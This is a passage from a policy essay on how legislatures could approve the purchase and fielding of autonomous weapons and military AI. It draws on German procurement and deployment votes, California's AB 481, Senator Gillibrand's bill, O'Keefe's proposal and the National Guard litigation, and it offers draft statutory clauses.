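The committee handles so many purchases that it may not be able to examine each one closely. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026) counts 103 submissions in 2025, worth more than €83.5 billion, and 68 decisions in 2026 up to 4 November. In the last sitting of that count, the committee passed six contracts worth almost €1.5 billion, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026). hartpunkt's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt fünf Rüstungsvorhaben im Wert von 2,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports that it passed five more a week later, worth just over €2.5 billion. The extreme case is 17 December 2025, when the committee approved 30 projects,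 according to Chomsky's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects*. An eight-hour sitting spent only on these projects would have allowed 16 minutes for each, at an average value of about €1.7 billion.

The committee does most of its reading before the sitting and sometimes objects to a purchase. In April 2026 it paused an order for fuel containers after the price per unit rose 105 percent. In July it took four frigates off its agenda over doubts about the design, then approved them within days on conditions that included quarterly reports. These interventions mostly concerned price, delivery and performance. They show that members read the contracts, but not that members would refuse a well-run program because they thought the weapon itself was a bad idea.

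IMI, a German anti-militarist research group, made this complaint about the loitering munitions. These were the first dedicated attack drones the armed forces had proposed to buy, and the public argument was about whether they worked as promised. The members may also have sometimes lacked the facts for a broader argument. Shortly before the Rheinmetall vote, the left-wing newspaper junge Welt cited a Der Spiegel report that the members had not yet received prices or quantities. The ministry signed that contract in the spring, so the members evidently agreed to it.

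There is pressure to end the procedure. In August 2025 the head of the procurement agency reopened a debate about the threshold, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). In September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defense committee, went further. According to *Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026), he wants parliament to be involved earlier. In Großwald's account, he would replace the contract votes with a parliamentary body that oversees defense planning. He has a point that the ministry has already chosen the weapon and the seller by the time a contract arrives. But an oversight body without a vote on contracts would have no veto, so the armed forces could end up with a weapon the body's members had objected to.

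Congress could not copy the German procedure unchanged, because *INS v. Chadha* rules out committee vetoes. Both houses and the president would have to act on each contract, and Congress could hardly do that a hundred times a year. It could act on a few weapon types a year, which is another reason for an American drafter to prefer a rule based on weapon type to a contract threshold.

### California's AB 481 and San Francisco's robots

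California's Assembly Bill 481, which took effect in January 2022, covers city and campus police, sheriffs, district attorneys' offices and probation departments, but not state agencies such as the Highway Patrol. It applies to a list of equipment types, regardless of price, that includes armored vehicles, tear gas, some firearms, and remotely piloted aircraft and ground vehicles. Before an agency acquires anything on the list, the body that oversees it, usually a city council or county board of supervisors, must adopt a written policy for the equipment's use by ordinance in a public meeting. It may do so only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would serve the same safety purpose and that the policy will protect civil rights.

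To prevent evasions that a contract threshold would miss, the law requires an agency to get approval before it applies for a grant, accepts a gift, borrows or leases equipment, or uses equipment it already owns for a new purpose. In 2023 a private foundation offered the Los Angeles police a dog-shaped robot worth nearly $280,000. The city council had to vote even though the city was not paying for the robot. The council accepted it by 8 to 4 and required quarterly reports on its use.

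Evidence on compliance is thin, and California has no official compliance rate because the law assigns no state office to check compliance and sets no fine for a breach. Each agency must publish an annual report on its equipment, and the elected body must then renew the policy, change it or withdraw approval. Checking therefore falls to councils, which mostly approve what their police request, and to campaign groups that read the inventories. The exemption for standard-issue weapons is a recurring source of dispute. San Francisco's police used it in 2022 to leave hundreds of assault rifles off their inventory. An agency that can declare a weapon standard issue can partly decide what its overseers review, and an exemption for "routine" autonomous systems would create the same problem.

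San Francisco also had 17 remote-controlled ground robots, 12 of them working. It had acquired them over roughly the previous decade, mainly for bomb disposal and reconnaissance, and none as weapons. AB 481 still required a use policy for them, and a supervisor, Aaron Peskin, proposed a sentence barring the use of robots as force against any person. The police struck it out, and their version allowed robots as a deadly-force option when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good.

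The department said it did not plan to mount guns on the robots but might attach an explosive charge to one to stop an armed attacker. Dallas police had done this in July 2016, when they used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. Supporters of the policy argued that the alternative in such a case may be to send in more officers, who could be shot. Opponents thought that police would use robots to kill too readily once they had permission, and that residents of heavily policed neighborhoods would bear the risk.

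On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy allowing police to use robots for deadly force, after adding that only a few senior officers could authorize it. The vote drew protests and national press coverage. The city's ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality, but on 6 December the board reversed itself, barred robots from using deadly force and sent the question back to a committee.

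The purchase decisions would never have raised this issue, because a council approving a bomb-disposal robot is thinking about bomb disposal. The issue came up because the law also covered new uses of existing equipment and required the police to put those uses in writing. The week between the two votes also mattered, because a single vote in a closed committee, which is how Germany approves its contracts, would have left the permission in force.

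### Why money leaves a trail, and where it stops

A purchase veto is easier to enforce than a veto at any later point because contracts and payments leave records and because a purchase involves people outside the agency. A seller with its own lawyers will hesitate to deliver goods if the contract may be void and the bill may go unpaid. Listed companies also have to tell investors about large orders. When Rheinmetall cut its 2026 sales forecast in November, it explained that an order for armored vehicles, worth just over €20 billion, could not come before 2027, so anyone who read the statement could tell that the German government had not yet signed.

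There is much less of a purchase record when an agency arms a machine it already owns. The Heron and the San Francisco robots were general-purpose machines that an agency could arm without buying another vehicle. In Germany the missiles were expensive enough to need a vote, but police departments already hold explosives, so arming a robot may cost them almost nothing.

Software also makes this harder, because an update can let a drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks or adding an item to the inventory. CSIS notes that drone makers such as Anduril and AeroVironment ship their own control software with their products, and that the Pentagon has made the Maven Smart System, its AI targeting software, a permanent program. An agency can therefore buy the machine in one year and acquire the autonomy later, through a license that covers many other things. Ukraine's Delta, the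 software that coordinates its drones, began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and grew one application at a time, so a legislature would have had no clear point at which to approve it as a weapon.

A more familiar problem is that a single vote can cover a very large budget. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over its effort to buy drones in large numbers, started in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS reports that the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Congress can cut the request, but if it approves the full amount as a single line, one vote will cover enough money to buy around 1.5 million drones at the LUCAS price, though the group would spend much of it on other things. Requiring approval for each contract above a threshold could create the opposite problem of too many votes. Divided into contracts of $25 million,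 $54 billion would make more than 2,000 of them, about twenty times the number the German committee handled in 2025.

Germany's published defense budget also groups purchases under general headings. The government lists individual projects in secret notes that members of the budget and defense committees may inspect. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) found in *Geheime Erläuterungen zum Einzelplan 14 des Bundeshaushaltsplans* (2023) that these notes do not bind the government, so a vote for the budget does not limit the ministry to the listed projects. The contract votes partly fill that gap, which is a strong argument for keeping them.

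Internal approvals are open to pressure in a way that outside ones are not. Vincent reports that under Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 5 November 2026, officials must now record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the joint task force in charge of countering drones. An official who refuses a request creates a record that his superiors can hold against him, while a careless approval creates no similar record. The corrected version of the memo also dropped a line assigning a particular department lawyer to help coordinate a review before fielding, though completed legal reviews still go to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

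Hegseth has a reasonable case for speed here because unidentified drones have flown over American bases in growing numbers, and most counter-drone weapons destroy machines. Still, he changed the incentives of everyone who might refuse approval without abolishing any reviews. He could not change a legislature's incentives this way. A law could at least require officials to record approvals that go wrong as carefully as refusals.

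A clause that closes most of these gaps might read as follows.

> No agency may buy, lease, borrow or accept an autonomous weapon system, or alter a system it holds so that it becomes one, until the legislature has approved the type of system, the number the agency may hold and the permitted uses. No public money may be spent on any of these actions before that approval. "Autonomous weapon system" includes software that selects targets for other weapons. An appropriation counts as approval only if it cites this section.

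The word "alter" covers the armed robot and the software update, and the number deals with bulk budgets. The clause would also cover systems that few people object to, such as a ship's defenses against missiles, so a drafter would want to exempt them by name or have the legislature approve them together. Software is still the weak point because outsiders cannot see an update, so the clause needs inspectors with access to the code and test records, and a duty on contractors to report any change that adds target selection.

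### A seller that sets its own conditions

A vendor can refuse to sell, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to use that power to limit military use of its AI model, Claude. It supplied the Pentagon under terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two restrictions, and that the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive steps against the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage.

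Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and kill targets without a person involved, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can infer from data the government can buy. It also argued that a company may decide what it sells. The Pentagon replied that an elected government decides how to use its weapons and that a contractor should not be able to overrule it. It said it had no plans for either use and that law and policy already governed both. It also argued that a vendor able to change or withdraw a model could endanger troops during an operation.

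In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

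Whichever side is right about the designation, a seller's condition is a poor replacement for a legislature's veto. Voters cannot remove a company's directors, and the condition ends with the contract. The buyer can also switch to another seller. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but other vendors could still see what might happen to them if they refused.

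The dispute did bring the "any lawful use" policy to wide public attention, which an ordinary procurement would not have done. If contracts permit every lawful use, the law is the only limit left at the point of purchase, and a statute that forbids a use binds the buyer whichever vendor wins. Congress could make Anthropic's two restrictions, or different ones, conditions for buying any military AI, so that no company would lose business to a less careful rival by insisting on them. Congress could also bar agencies from punishing a vendor that declines to sell for a stated use, which would keep vendors free to refuse without giving them a say over operations.

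### The fleet that already exists

Even a perfect purchase veto governs only new weapons. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed autonomous robots and replaces 1,000 worn-out ones each year. If the legislature refuses all further purchases, the army still has 9,000 robots after one year and 6,000 after a four-year presidential term. The last one wears out after ten years.

How much power the veto gives depends on how quickly the fleet turns over.

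| Units lost or retired each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 9,750 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The bottom row resembles one-way attack drones in a long war. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. The top row is closer to a fleet of ground robots in peacetime. It would also suit a usurper, who needs the machines for only a few days.

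To speed up the turnover, drafters could make approval expire after three years, so that the agency has to ask again to keep what it has. A ban on funds for upkeep would take longer to have an effect, because armies stockpile parts. Annual software licenses are the quickest route. If systems stop working when their licenses lapse, whoever approves the renewals can veto use of the entire fleet each year. But the Pentagon objected to this kind of dependence on a supplier in Anthropic's case, and a foreign enemy that broke into the licensing system could disable the fleet.

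AB 481 dealt more directly with equipment that agencies already owned. They had to begin seeking approval for any listed items by 1 May 2022. If the elected body had not approved a policy within 180 days of receiving it, the agency had to stop using the equipment until the body gave its approval.

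## Approval before fielding

A veto over purchases doesn't restrict armed robots that an army already owns, but the army still has to deploy them before it can use them. Approval before fielding applies at that step, to both old and new weapons, whenever an agency wants to use a system for a new mission, region or domestic role.

### What the approval has to name

Suppose Congress passed a law with one operative sentence: "Congress approves the fielding of attack drones to Central Command." That law would allow the command to swap the drones for a model that chooses its own targets, bring in ten times as many, use them against a country nobody had mentioned in the debate, and keep them for twenty years. To prevent this, the approval must specify the system, the mission, the region, the number, the changes the agency may make on its own, and the date when permission ends.

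The approved system has to include the software, which a law can identify by its hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the code. If anyone alters the code, the hash no longer matches.

The mission should describe both purpose and targets, since "striking missile launchers" permits much less than "supporting operations". The region should be the area where the system may use force, which can be far larger than where the agency keeps it. For example, a LUCAS squadron based in one country can hit several others. The number of systems matters because a dozen armed ground robots can guard a gate, while several thousand could occupy a capital.

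Rules for which changes are permitted after approval are hard to draft. Engineers update software constantly, and if every patch needed a vote, the agency would soon stop asking for one. The approval can let the agency fix security holes and improve batteries without a vote, but require a new one before it adds a class of target, widens the area of operation or removes a step that needs human confirmation. If the approval has an expiry date, a future president inherits it only until that date.

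An approval can be too detailed. If it covers only enemy launchers on trucks and the enemy moves them to boats, the commander must wait for Congress or break the law. Drafters can define types of military equipment abroad fairly loosely while setting strict limits on places, numbers and any use at home.

### Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill contains a veto over fielding alongside much weaker controls.

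The weaker controls apply to "high-consequence" uses of AI. These include support for lethal targeting, cyber operations that affect outside networks, AI analysis of people in the United States, autonomous weapons, and anything else the defense secretary designates as posing a serious risk. Before operational deployment, an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior must find in writing that the department has tested the system realistically, reviewed its legality, documented its known failures, trained its operators and set up logs.

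This approval stays inside the Pentagon. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* what the law would achieve if an under secretary like Emil Michael, who advocates military AI, could sign the approval. The signature would still help investigators afterward because it would name a responsible person.

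The secretary must also notify the two armed services committees at least 15 days ahead. In "extraordinary circumstances" he may instead notify them, with an explanation, up to 48 hours after deployment. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, describes this as notice before operational deployment, but the bill itself requires notice only before the *initial* deployment of a *category* of use. If the Pentagon gave notice of AI targeting support in one theater, it could extend the practice to another without notifying the committees again. It could even argue that it owes no notice for that category because it already uses such tools. According to Responsible Statecraft, American forces used AI targeting tools against over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war.

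The bill is much stricter on autonomous weapons, which the department could not develop, buy, field or use unless an exception applied. The exceptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, certain operator-supervised defenses of crewed ships and bases, the interception of surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal, non-kinetic systems aimed at equipment. A semi-autonomous weapon loses its exception if its makers intend it to pick its own targets in any mode, so the department could not field a drone with a dormant autonomous mode and switch that mode on later.

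Even for an excepted system, the defense committees must receive a certificate from the secretary 30 days before fielding. He must identify the exception, the mission, the area and the time limits, and disclose any substantial change to the algorithms since the last certificate. But the bill does not clearly require a new certificate when the department changes a system that is already in the field. Read literally, the bill also requires a certificate for even ordinary homing missiles, which count as semi-autonomous, and the Pentagon would probably respond with bulk certificates that nobody reads.

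The department may field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval. The secretary first sends the armed services committees a request with a classified annex. The annex explains why a weapon under closer human control could not do the job and sets out the limits on place, time and targets. It also includes a legal opinion from the department's general counsel and a plan for preventing unintended escalation.

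The bill has a fast-track procedure. A member must introduce the resolution within 30 days of the request, and after another 20 days the committee can no longer hold it back. In the Senate, any member can then move to take it up, debate lasts at most ten hours, and nobody can offer amendments. A simple majority is enough. A request could therefore reach the Senate floor within about 50 days, even if its sponsor waited until the last moment. That is shorter than the four months between Hegseth's order to speed up drone fielding and the announcement of the LUCAS squadron. House members have no matching right to force a vote, so their leaders could leave the resolution on the calendar.

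This procedure has a central drafting mistake. The resolution must "specifically" name the system and the authorized missions, but the fast track applies only to a resolution with prescribed wording that names neither. That wording refers only to "the autonomous weapon system described in the request" and gives the date. A resolution that named the system and missions would therefore lose its protection from delay, while one that used the prescribed wording might fail the naming requirement. Adding blanks to the prescribed wording for the name, mission, region and number would solve the problem, with a classified schedule for details that an enemy could use.

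An approval lasts three years. To renew it, the secretary must certify that the system operated within the approved limits, and Congress must vote again. Every president would therefore need at least one renewal to keep an inherited weapon in service for a full four-year term. Software can change a lot in three years, which is another reason to spell out permitted changes.

The U.S. Senate text does not require anyone to state the number of units, so Congress could approve a system after a trial with 50 and later find 5,000 in the field. The text also has no penalty clause, which González asked about too. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the exceptions were strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

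The bill has poor prospects in this form. No other lawmakers had joined Gillibrand when she announced it, and her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense act, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The Senate committee largely followed the Coons-Reed text instead, the Arms Control Association reports. Senator Elissa Slotkin's competing bill would let the defense secretary waive its limits in extraordinary circumstances. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that national security bills often have such waivers, but that an affirmative vote is preferable for AI that could kill civilians with almost no human involvement.

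### O'Keefe's list of protected functions

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a veto that depends on what the government wants the AI to do, rather than on the kind of weapon, as Gillibrand's does. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", functions in which abuse could threaten the constitutional order and a remedy afterward would come too late. O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.

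AI would then be illegal in those functions unless a statute allowed it. O'Keefe compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that bars the military from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. Congress would exempt in advance AI that seems unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI built for a limited task. It would also exempt testing and development, because the executive needs a working prototype before it can ask for permission to use one. A weakness of Gillibrand's bill is that it bans development of most autonomous weapons without making clear when a request to Congress lifts the ban.

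The executive would build and test a system with generous funding, consulting the committees as it went. It would then send Congress a detailed proposal covering the AI models, their safeguards, the test results, the people allowed to operate the system, and its permitted and forbidden uses. After negotiation, Congress would pass an ordinary law approving only that deployment. The law could allow some modifications and rule out others, let the deployment grow in stages, and void the approval if any condition is breached. Employees who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

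O'Keefe wants Congress to vote on each system because it cannot write rules in advance for every choice an AI will face, but it can judge a particular system. He compares this to Senate confirmation, where senators can question a nominee and look at his record without a complete legal definition of good character. The Senate confirms only the most senior officials because it would have no time to vote on every clerk. But if a few AI systems do the work of a whole department, their design matters as much as the choice of its head.

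A drafter who borrows O'Keefe's scheme should exclude weapons from its exemption for narrow AI. O'Keefe thinks narrow systems are unlikely to displace civil servants to a destabilizing degree. That may be right for office work, but a drone that recognizes and shoots people is also narrow AI, and 5,000 of them could replace many soldiers. The penalties also need a better model than the Antideficiency Act, which O'Keefe cites, given its lack of prosecutions. His penalties for vendors look more promising because a company has assets to lose and cannot easily rely on a president to protect its staff.

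O'Keefe grants that it is reasonable to object that Congress is unpopular, polarized and gridlocked, but argues that automating the executive branch without more aggressive oversight would be disastrous. He also points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. This precedent shows that such detailed control is constitutional, but not that the present Congress would exercise it.

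The harm from gridlock depends on what happens while Congress does nothing. If Congress never approves an armed AI for use in American cities, police and human soldiers carry on as they do now, and the country loses rather little. But soldiers may die if Congress never approves a weapon that an enemy has already fielded in large numbers. An approval rule is therefore easier to defend for domestic roles than for foreign wars. In this respect, O'Keefe's list, which covers military deployments only at home, is better chosen than Gillibrand's general ban.

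To give Congress more expertise, O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, some shared nonpartisan experts, security clearances and its own secure computers. Members could try out a prototype there, and staff could check whether the executive's tests were sound. Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but defunded it in 1995 and has not revived it despite frequent calls to do so. O'Keefe admits that new staff alone are unlikely to make Congress more active. Still, a small office that reviews a few systems each year is a modest request of a Congress that already employs thousands of staff.

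To reduce the loss of speed, his design lets the executive test AI without approval and make routine changes after approval. He adds that AI acts so fast and on such a scale that review before deployment matters at least as much as review afterward. This works for a planned program, but he offers no separate procedure for an imminent attack, and the essay is mostly about functions where delay is tolerable.

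### Germany's votes on sending troops

Germany has required parliamentary consent to field soldiers, though not machines, for more than thirty years. Its constitution does not plainly require a vote on foreign missions, but the Federal Constitutional Court inferred the requirement on 12 July 1994, in a dispute over German participation in operations around Yugoslavia and in Somalia. It ruled, based on the constitution's defense provisions and German practice since 1918, that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to deploy armed forces, in principle beforehand. The Bundestag decides by simple majority and can refuse a mission, but it has no power to order one.

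The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 turned the ruling into a procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area of operations, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, the capabilities of the force, the planned duration and the expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. For small, low-risk missions and unchanged renewals, consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of members ask for a debate within seven days.

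The German government may act before the Bundestag consents if there is imminent danger, or to rescue people whose lives would be put at risk by a public debate. It must inform the Bundestag and ask for consent without delay, and if the Bundestag refuses, the mission has to end. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent to any mission at any time, without the government's agreement. The American War Powers Resolution, by contrast, lets a president start operations and then sets a time limit.

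| What the approval covers | Gillibrand's resolution | O'Keefe's approval law | German mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Named | Models, safeguards and test results | Capabilities of the force |
| Mission | Named | Permitted uses, forbidden uses and operators | Stated |
| Region | In the classified request | Left to Congress | Stated |
| Numbers | Not required | Congress may limit the scale | Maximum number of soldiers |
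| Changes | No rule for approved systems | Lists of permitted and forbidden changes | New consent for a larger or different mission |
| Expiry | Three years | Optional | Stated, usually a year or less |

The Bundestag appears never to have refused a government request to deploy soldiers. It came closest on 16 November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied a vote on sending up to 3,900 soldiers for the American-led campaign against terrorism to a vote of confidence in his government. He won 336 votes and needed 334. A government that depends on a majority in parliament rarely asks for something its own members will reject, and it often negotiates limits with them first. The Bundestag's record is therefore weak evidence of how often a US Congress, which the president's opponents may control, would refuse.

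Germany's requirement that the Bundestag approve military deployments is better evidence about delay. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the German cabinet agreed on 1 December to join operations against Islamic State, and the Bundestag approved up to 1,200 soldiers on 4 December. Critics complained that it had moved too fast. When Kabul fell in August 2021, German troops began evacuating people on 16 August, the Bundestag consented on 25 August, and the last evacuation flights left the next day. The armed forces can also prepare while they wait. In February 2024 the frigate *Hessen* left port for the Red Sea 15 days before the vote on its mission. Even so, allies have worried that Germany might pull its people out of a shared unit at a bad moment. A commission led by former defense minister Volker Rühe examined the problem and in 2015 recommended keeping the vote and clarifying the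 law.

The courts have enforced the rule, but slowly. During the Iraq war in 2003, German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without a parliamentary mandate. The Free Democrats, then in opposition, sued, and in May 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have sought one. German parliamentary groups can bring such cases in their own name, which members of Congress generally cannot, but the ruling still came five years after the flights.

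In the other important case, two German military transport planes with armed soldiers aboard evacuated 132 people, 22 of them German, from Nafurah in Libya on 26 February 2011. The government never asked for the Bundestag's consent, and the Greens sued. On 23 September 2015 the court held that the evacuation was an armed deployment even though nobody had fired, and that judges may fully review a government's claim of imminent danger. But the Greens lost because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could have voted, so there were no troops left to recall. The government owed parliament only prompt and full information.

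This rule makes sense for a rescue flight but would be a poor one for attack drones. A drone raid can begin and end in an afternoon, so under the Libya ruling one genuine emergency strike after another might never come to a vote. A statute on armed AI could require a vote even after the operation has ended, and bar any repetition if approval is refused.

The German law also defines a deployment by whether soldiers are, or are likely to be, involved in armed action, and it caps the number of soldiers, so a hundred soldiers can stay within their mandate while their drone fleet grows from 50 to 5,000. The German brigade in Lithuania, which is due to receive the HX-2 and Virtus attack drones, needs no mandate at all, because it is on allied territory in peacetime and the government does not expect it to fight. The Bundestag's committee had a say when the ministry bought these drones, but parliament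 will not vote on placing them in Lithuania unless fighting looks likely.

The German constitution lets the government use the armed forces against organized armed insurgents in an internal emergency that overwhelms the police, but the government must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. The Bundesrat represents the state governments, so it could end the deployment even if the chancellor had a loyal majority in the Bundestag. Under INS v. Chadha, an American statute could not give one house of Congress this power.

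### The National Guard in American cities

The United States does not require Congress to approve each domestic deployment. However, each state's governor, who is outside the president's chain of command, controls its National Guard, a part-time force that also serves as a military reserve, unless the president calls it into federal service. In 2025 President Trump sent the Guard into five cities. States United's *Backgrounder* gives an account, with dates, of the litigation to January 2026. States United is a nonprofit that represented retired military leaders who opposed the Washington deployment.

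| City | Troops | Governor | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | About 4,000 California Guard and 700 Marines, June | Opposed | Troops stayed until 15 December |
| Washington | District Guard and over 1,300 from other states, August | None | A judge blocked it in November, and an appeals court let it continue |
| Memphis | Tennessee Guard, October | Agreed | A state judge ordered withdrawal, and an appeal paused the order |
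| Portland | 200 Oregon Guard, then units from other states, September and October | Opposed | A judge blocked it within days |
| Chicago | 300 Illinois Guard and 200 from Texas, October | Opposed | A judge blocked it within days, and the Supreme Court left the block in place |

In Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, Trump relied on a statute that lets the president call up the Guard in an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". He did not need that statute in Washington, because the District of Columbia has no governor and its Guard reports to him. Guard units sent there from the states stayed formally under their governors, who had agreed to send them.

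The courts' early decisions mattered more than their final ones. In Los Angeles, Trump called up the first troops on 7 June, and a judge ruled for Governor Gavin Newsom on 12 June. The federal appeals court for the western states put that ruling on hold, and the troops stayed. By September, when the judge found that the government had illegally used them to enforce civilian law, only 300 remained, and he did not order them to leave, according to OPB (2025). They left on 15 December, after a further ruling. In October 2026, 16 months after the troops arrived and ten after they left, the appeals court held that the deployment had been unlawful, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* (2026). That ruling may still restrain a later president. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*,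 considers it an important decision on whether courts can review a president's use of emergency powers.

In Chicago and Portland, judges acted before the troops could do much, and the appeals courts left the bans on deployment in force. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Texas troops sent to Illinois went home in November after waiting for weeks. The Portland case also shows why an order has to be precise about what it covers. When a judge barred the administration from using the Oregon Guard, it sent Guard troops from California and Texas, and the next day she had to extend the ban to every state's Guard. Similarly, if a law forbids fielding only one model of robot in a city, an agency can send a different one.

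The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the Chicago case in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), an interim order of 23 December. The majority reasoned that "regular forces" in the statute probably means the professional military, not civilian federal agents as the government had claimed. On that reading, the president must be unable to execute the laws with the military before he calls up the Guard, and this condition probably makes sense only where the military could lawfully execute the laws. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military to do so, and the government had named no exception. It relied instead on an inherent presidential power to protect federal staff and buildings, but it also argued that such protection does not count as executing the laws. The Court replied that, if so, such protection could hardly meet a condition about executing the laws. Three justices dissented, including Samuel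 Alito, who objected that the majority had adopted an argument Illinois had given up in the lower courts.

Eight days later Trump announced that he was removing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, according to JURIST's *Trump pulls National Guard out of Chicago, Los Angeles, and Portland* (2026). Although he had strongly resisted the lawsuits, he complied with the Supreme Court. Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) raises the question of whether the withdrawal was a change of policy or a tactical pause. The troops stayed in Washington, with an extension to the end of 2026, and appeals judges were still questioning the government in October about whether that deployment was legal, according to Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump’s DC National Guard deployment* (2026).

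The pattern fits the case for multi-institution approval quite well. The deployments ended where a governor sued to stop them, and lasted longest where the governor agreed or where there was no governor. But the governors' objections worked only because judges upheld them, which took six months in Los Angeles.

Autonomous weapons would weaken this check. Trump needed the Guard statute because he wanted to use state troops. A president with enough armed robots in the regular army would not need them, so the statute Trump lost on would not apply. The Posse Comitatus Act still would, since it restricts the people who use the army whether they send soldiers or machines. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in Trump v. Illinois on narrower grounds, noted that the ruling did not affect the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular forces, and he thought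 it might lead presidents to use the regular military more. The ruling also does not address the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops against a rebellion or serious obstruction of federal law without the consent of Congress or, in some cases, the governor.

A law requiring Congress to approve armed AI for domestic roles could close this gap for machines. It would need to apply "notwithstanding any other law" and name the Insurrection Act, or government lawyers would argue that the older emergency powers take priority. It could also require the governor's consent. Governors usually act faster than Congress, and many belong to a different party from the president. Presidents would object that a governor could then protect a local mob. Congress could address this by letting either approval suffice when a governor refuses to enforce a federal court order.

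### Troops that everyone can see, and drones in a warehouse

A requirement for approval before fielding is fairly easy to enforce against large human forces because they are hard to hide. Soldiers need transport, beds and food, and people film them. Governors could sue quickly in 2025 partly because nobody can hide 4,000 soldiers in a city. California Governor Gavin Newsom sued two days after the first order. The requirement is also fairly easy to enforce against large machines, since an armored robot needs a truck or a train, a maintenance crew and storage space.

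Small drones are harder to cover with a fielding rule. The army could keep a few hundred LUCAS drones in shipping containers, and if the law defines fielding as sending a system to a region, drones in storage would not count as fielded. Yet Fort Bragg in North Carolina is under 300 miles from Washington, well within a LUCAS drone's 500-mile range. A president could order a purely administrative transfer to a depot there, and no one would have reason to ask Congress for approval until the drones flew.

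A software update can also change a machine's role without moving it. If software restricted border drones to a strip along the frontier and to unarmed observation, an update could remove both limits overnight for every drone of that type. The contractor's engineers and perhaps the operators would know, but the update might be classified, which would make it risky for them to tell anyone.

Courts would find it hard to help, because a judge asked to decide whether a drone's software now permits crowd control would probably have only the department's own statements as evidence. In Illinois, the judge disbelieved the government's account of the protests because she could compare it with other evidence, such as grand juries' refusal to indict at least three of the people whose arrests the government cited.

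A fielding clause can address some of this by defining the region based on the system's reach and giving someone outside the executive the right to inspect.

> No agency may field an autonomous weapon system unless a law specifies the system and its software version, its mission, the area where it may use force, the maximum number allowed, and an expiry date within three years. An agency fields a system in an area when it places the system where it could use force there within 24 hours. Any change to the permitted targets, the area, the chain of command or the degree of human control counts as a new fielding. Auditors who answer to the legislature may count stored systems and check their software at any time.

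Under the 24-hour test, storing weapons at almost any depot in the United States would count as fielding them near an American city. To keep this manageable, Congress could approve the storage sites together once a year, with a limit for each, and auditors could check stocks against that list. New START, the arms control treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, offers a precedent. Under it, the two countries gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier and allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year. Drones are far more numerous than missiles and easier to hide, so auditors would have to rely on samples, along with purchase and shipping records.

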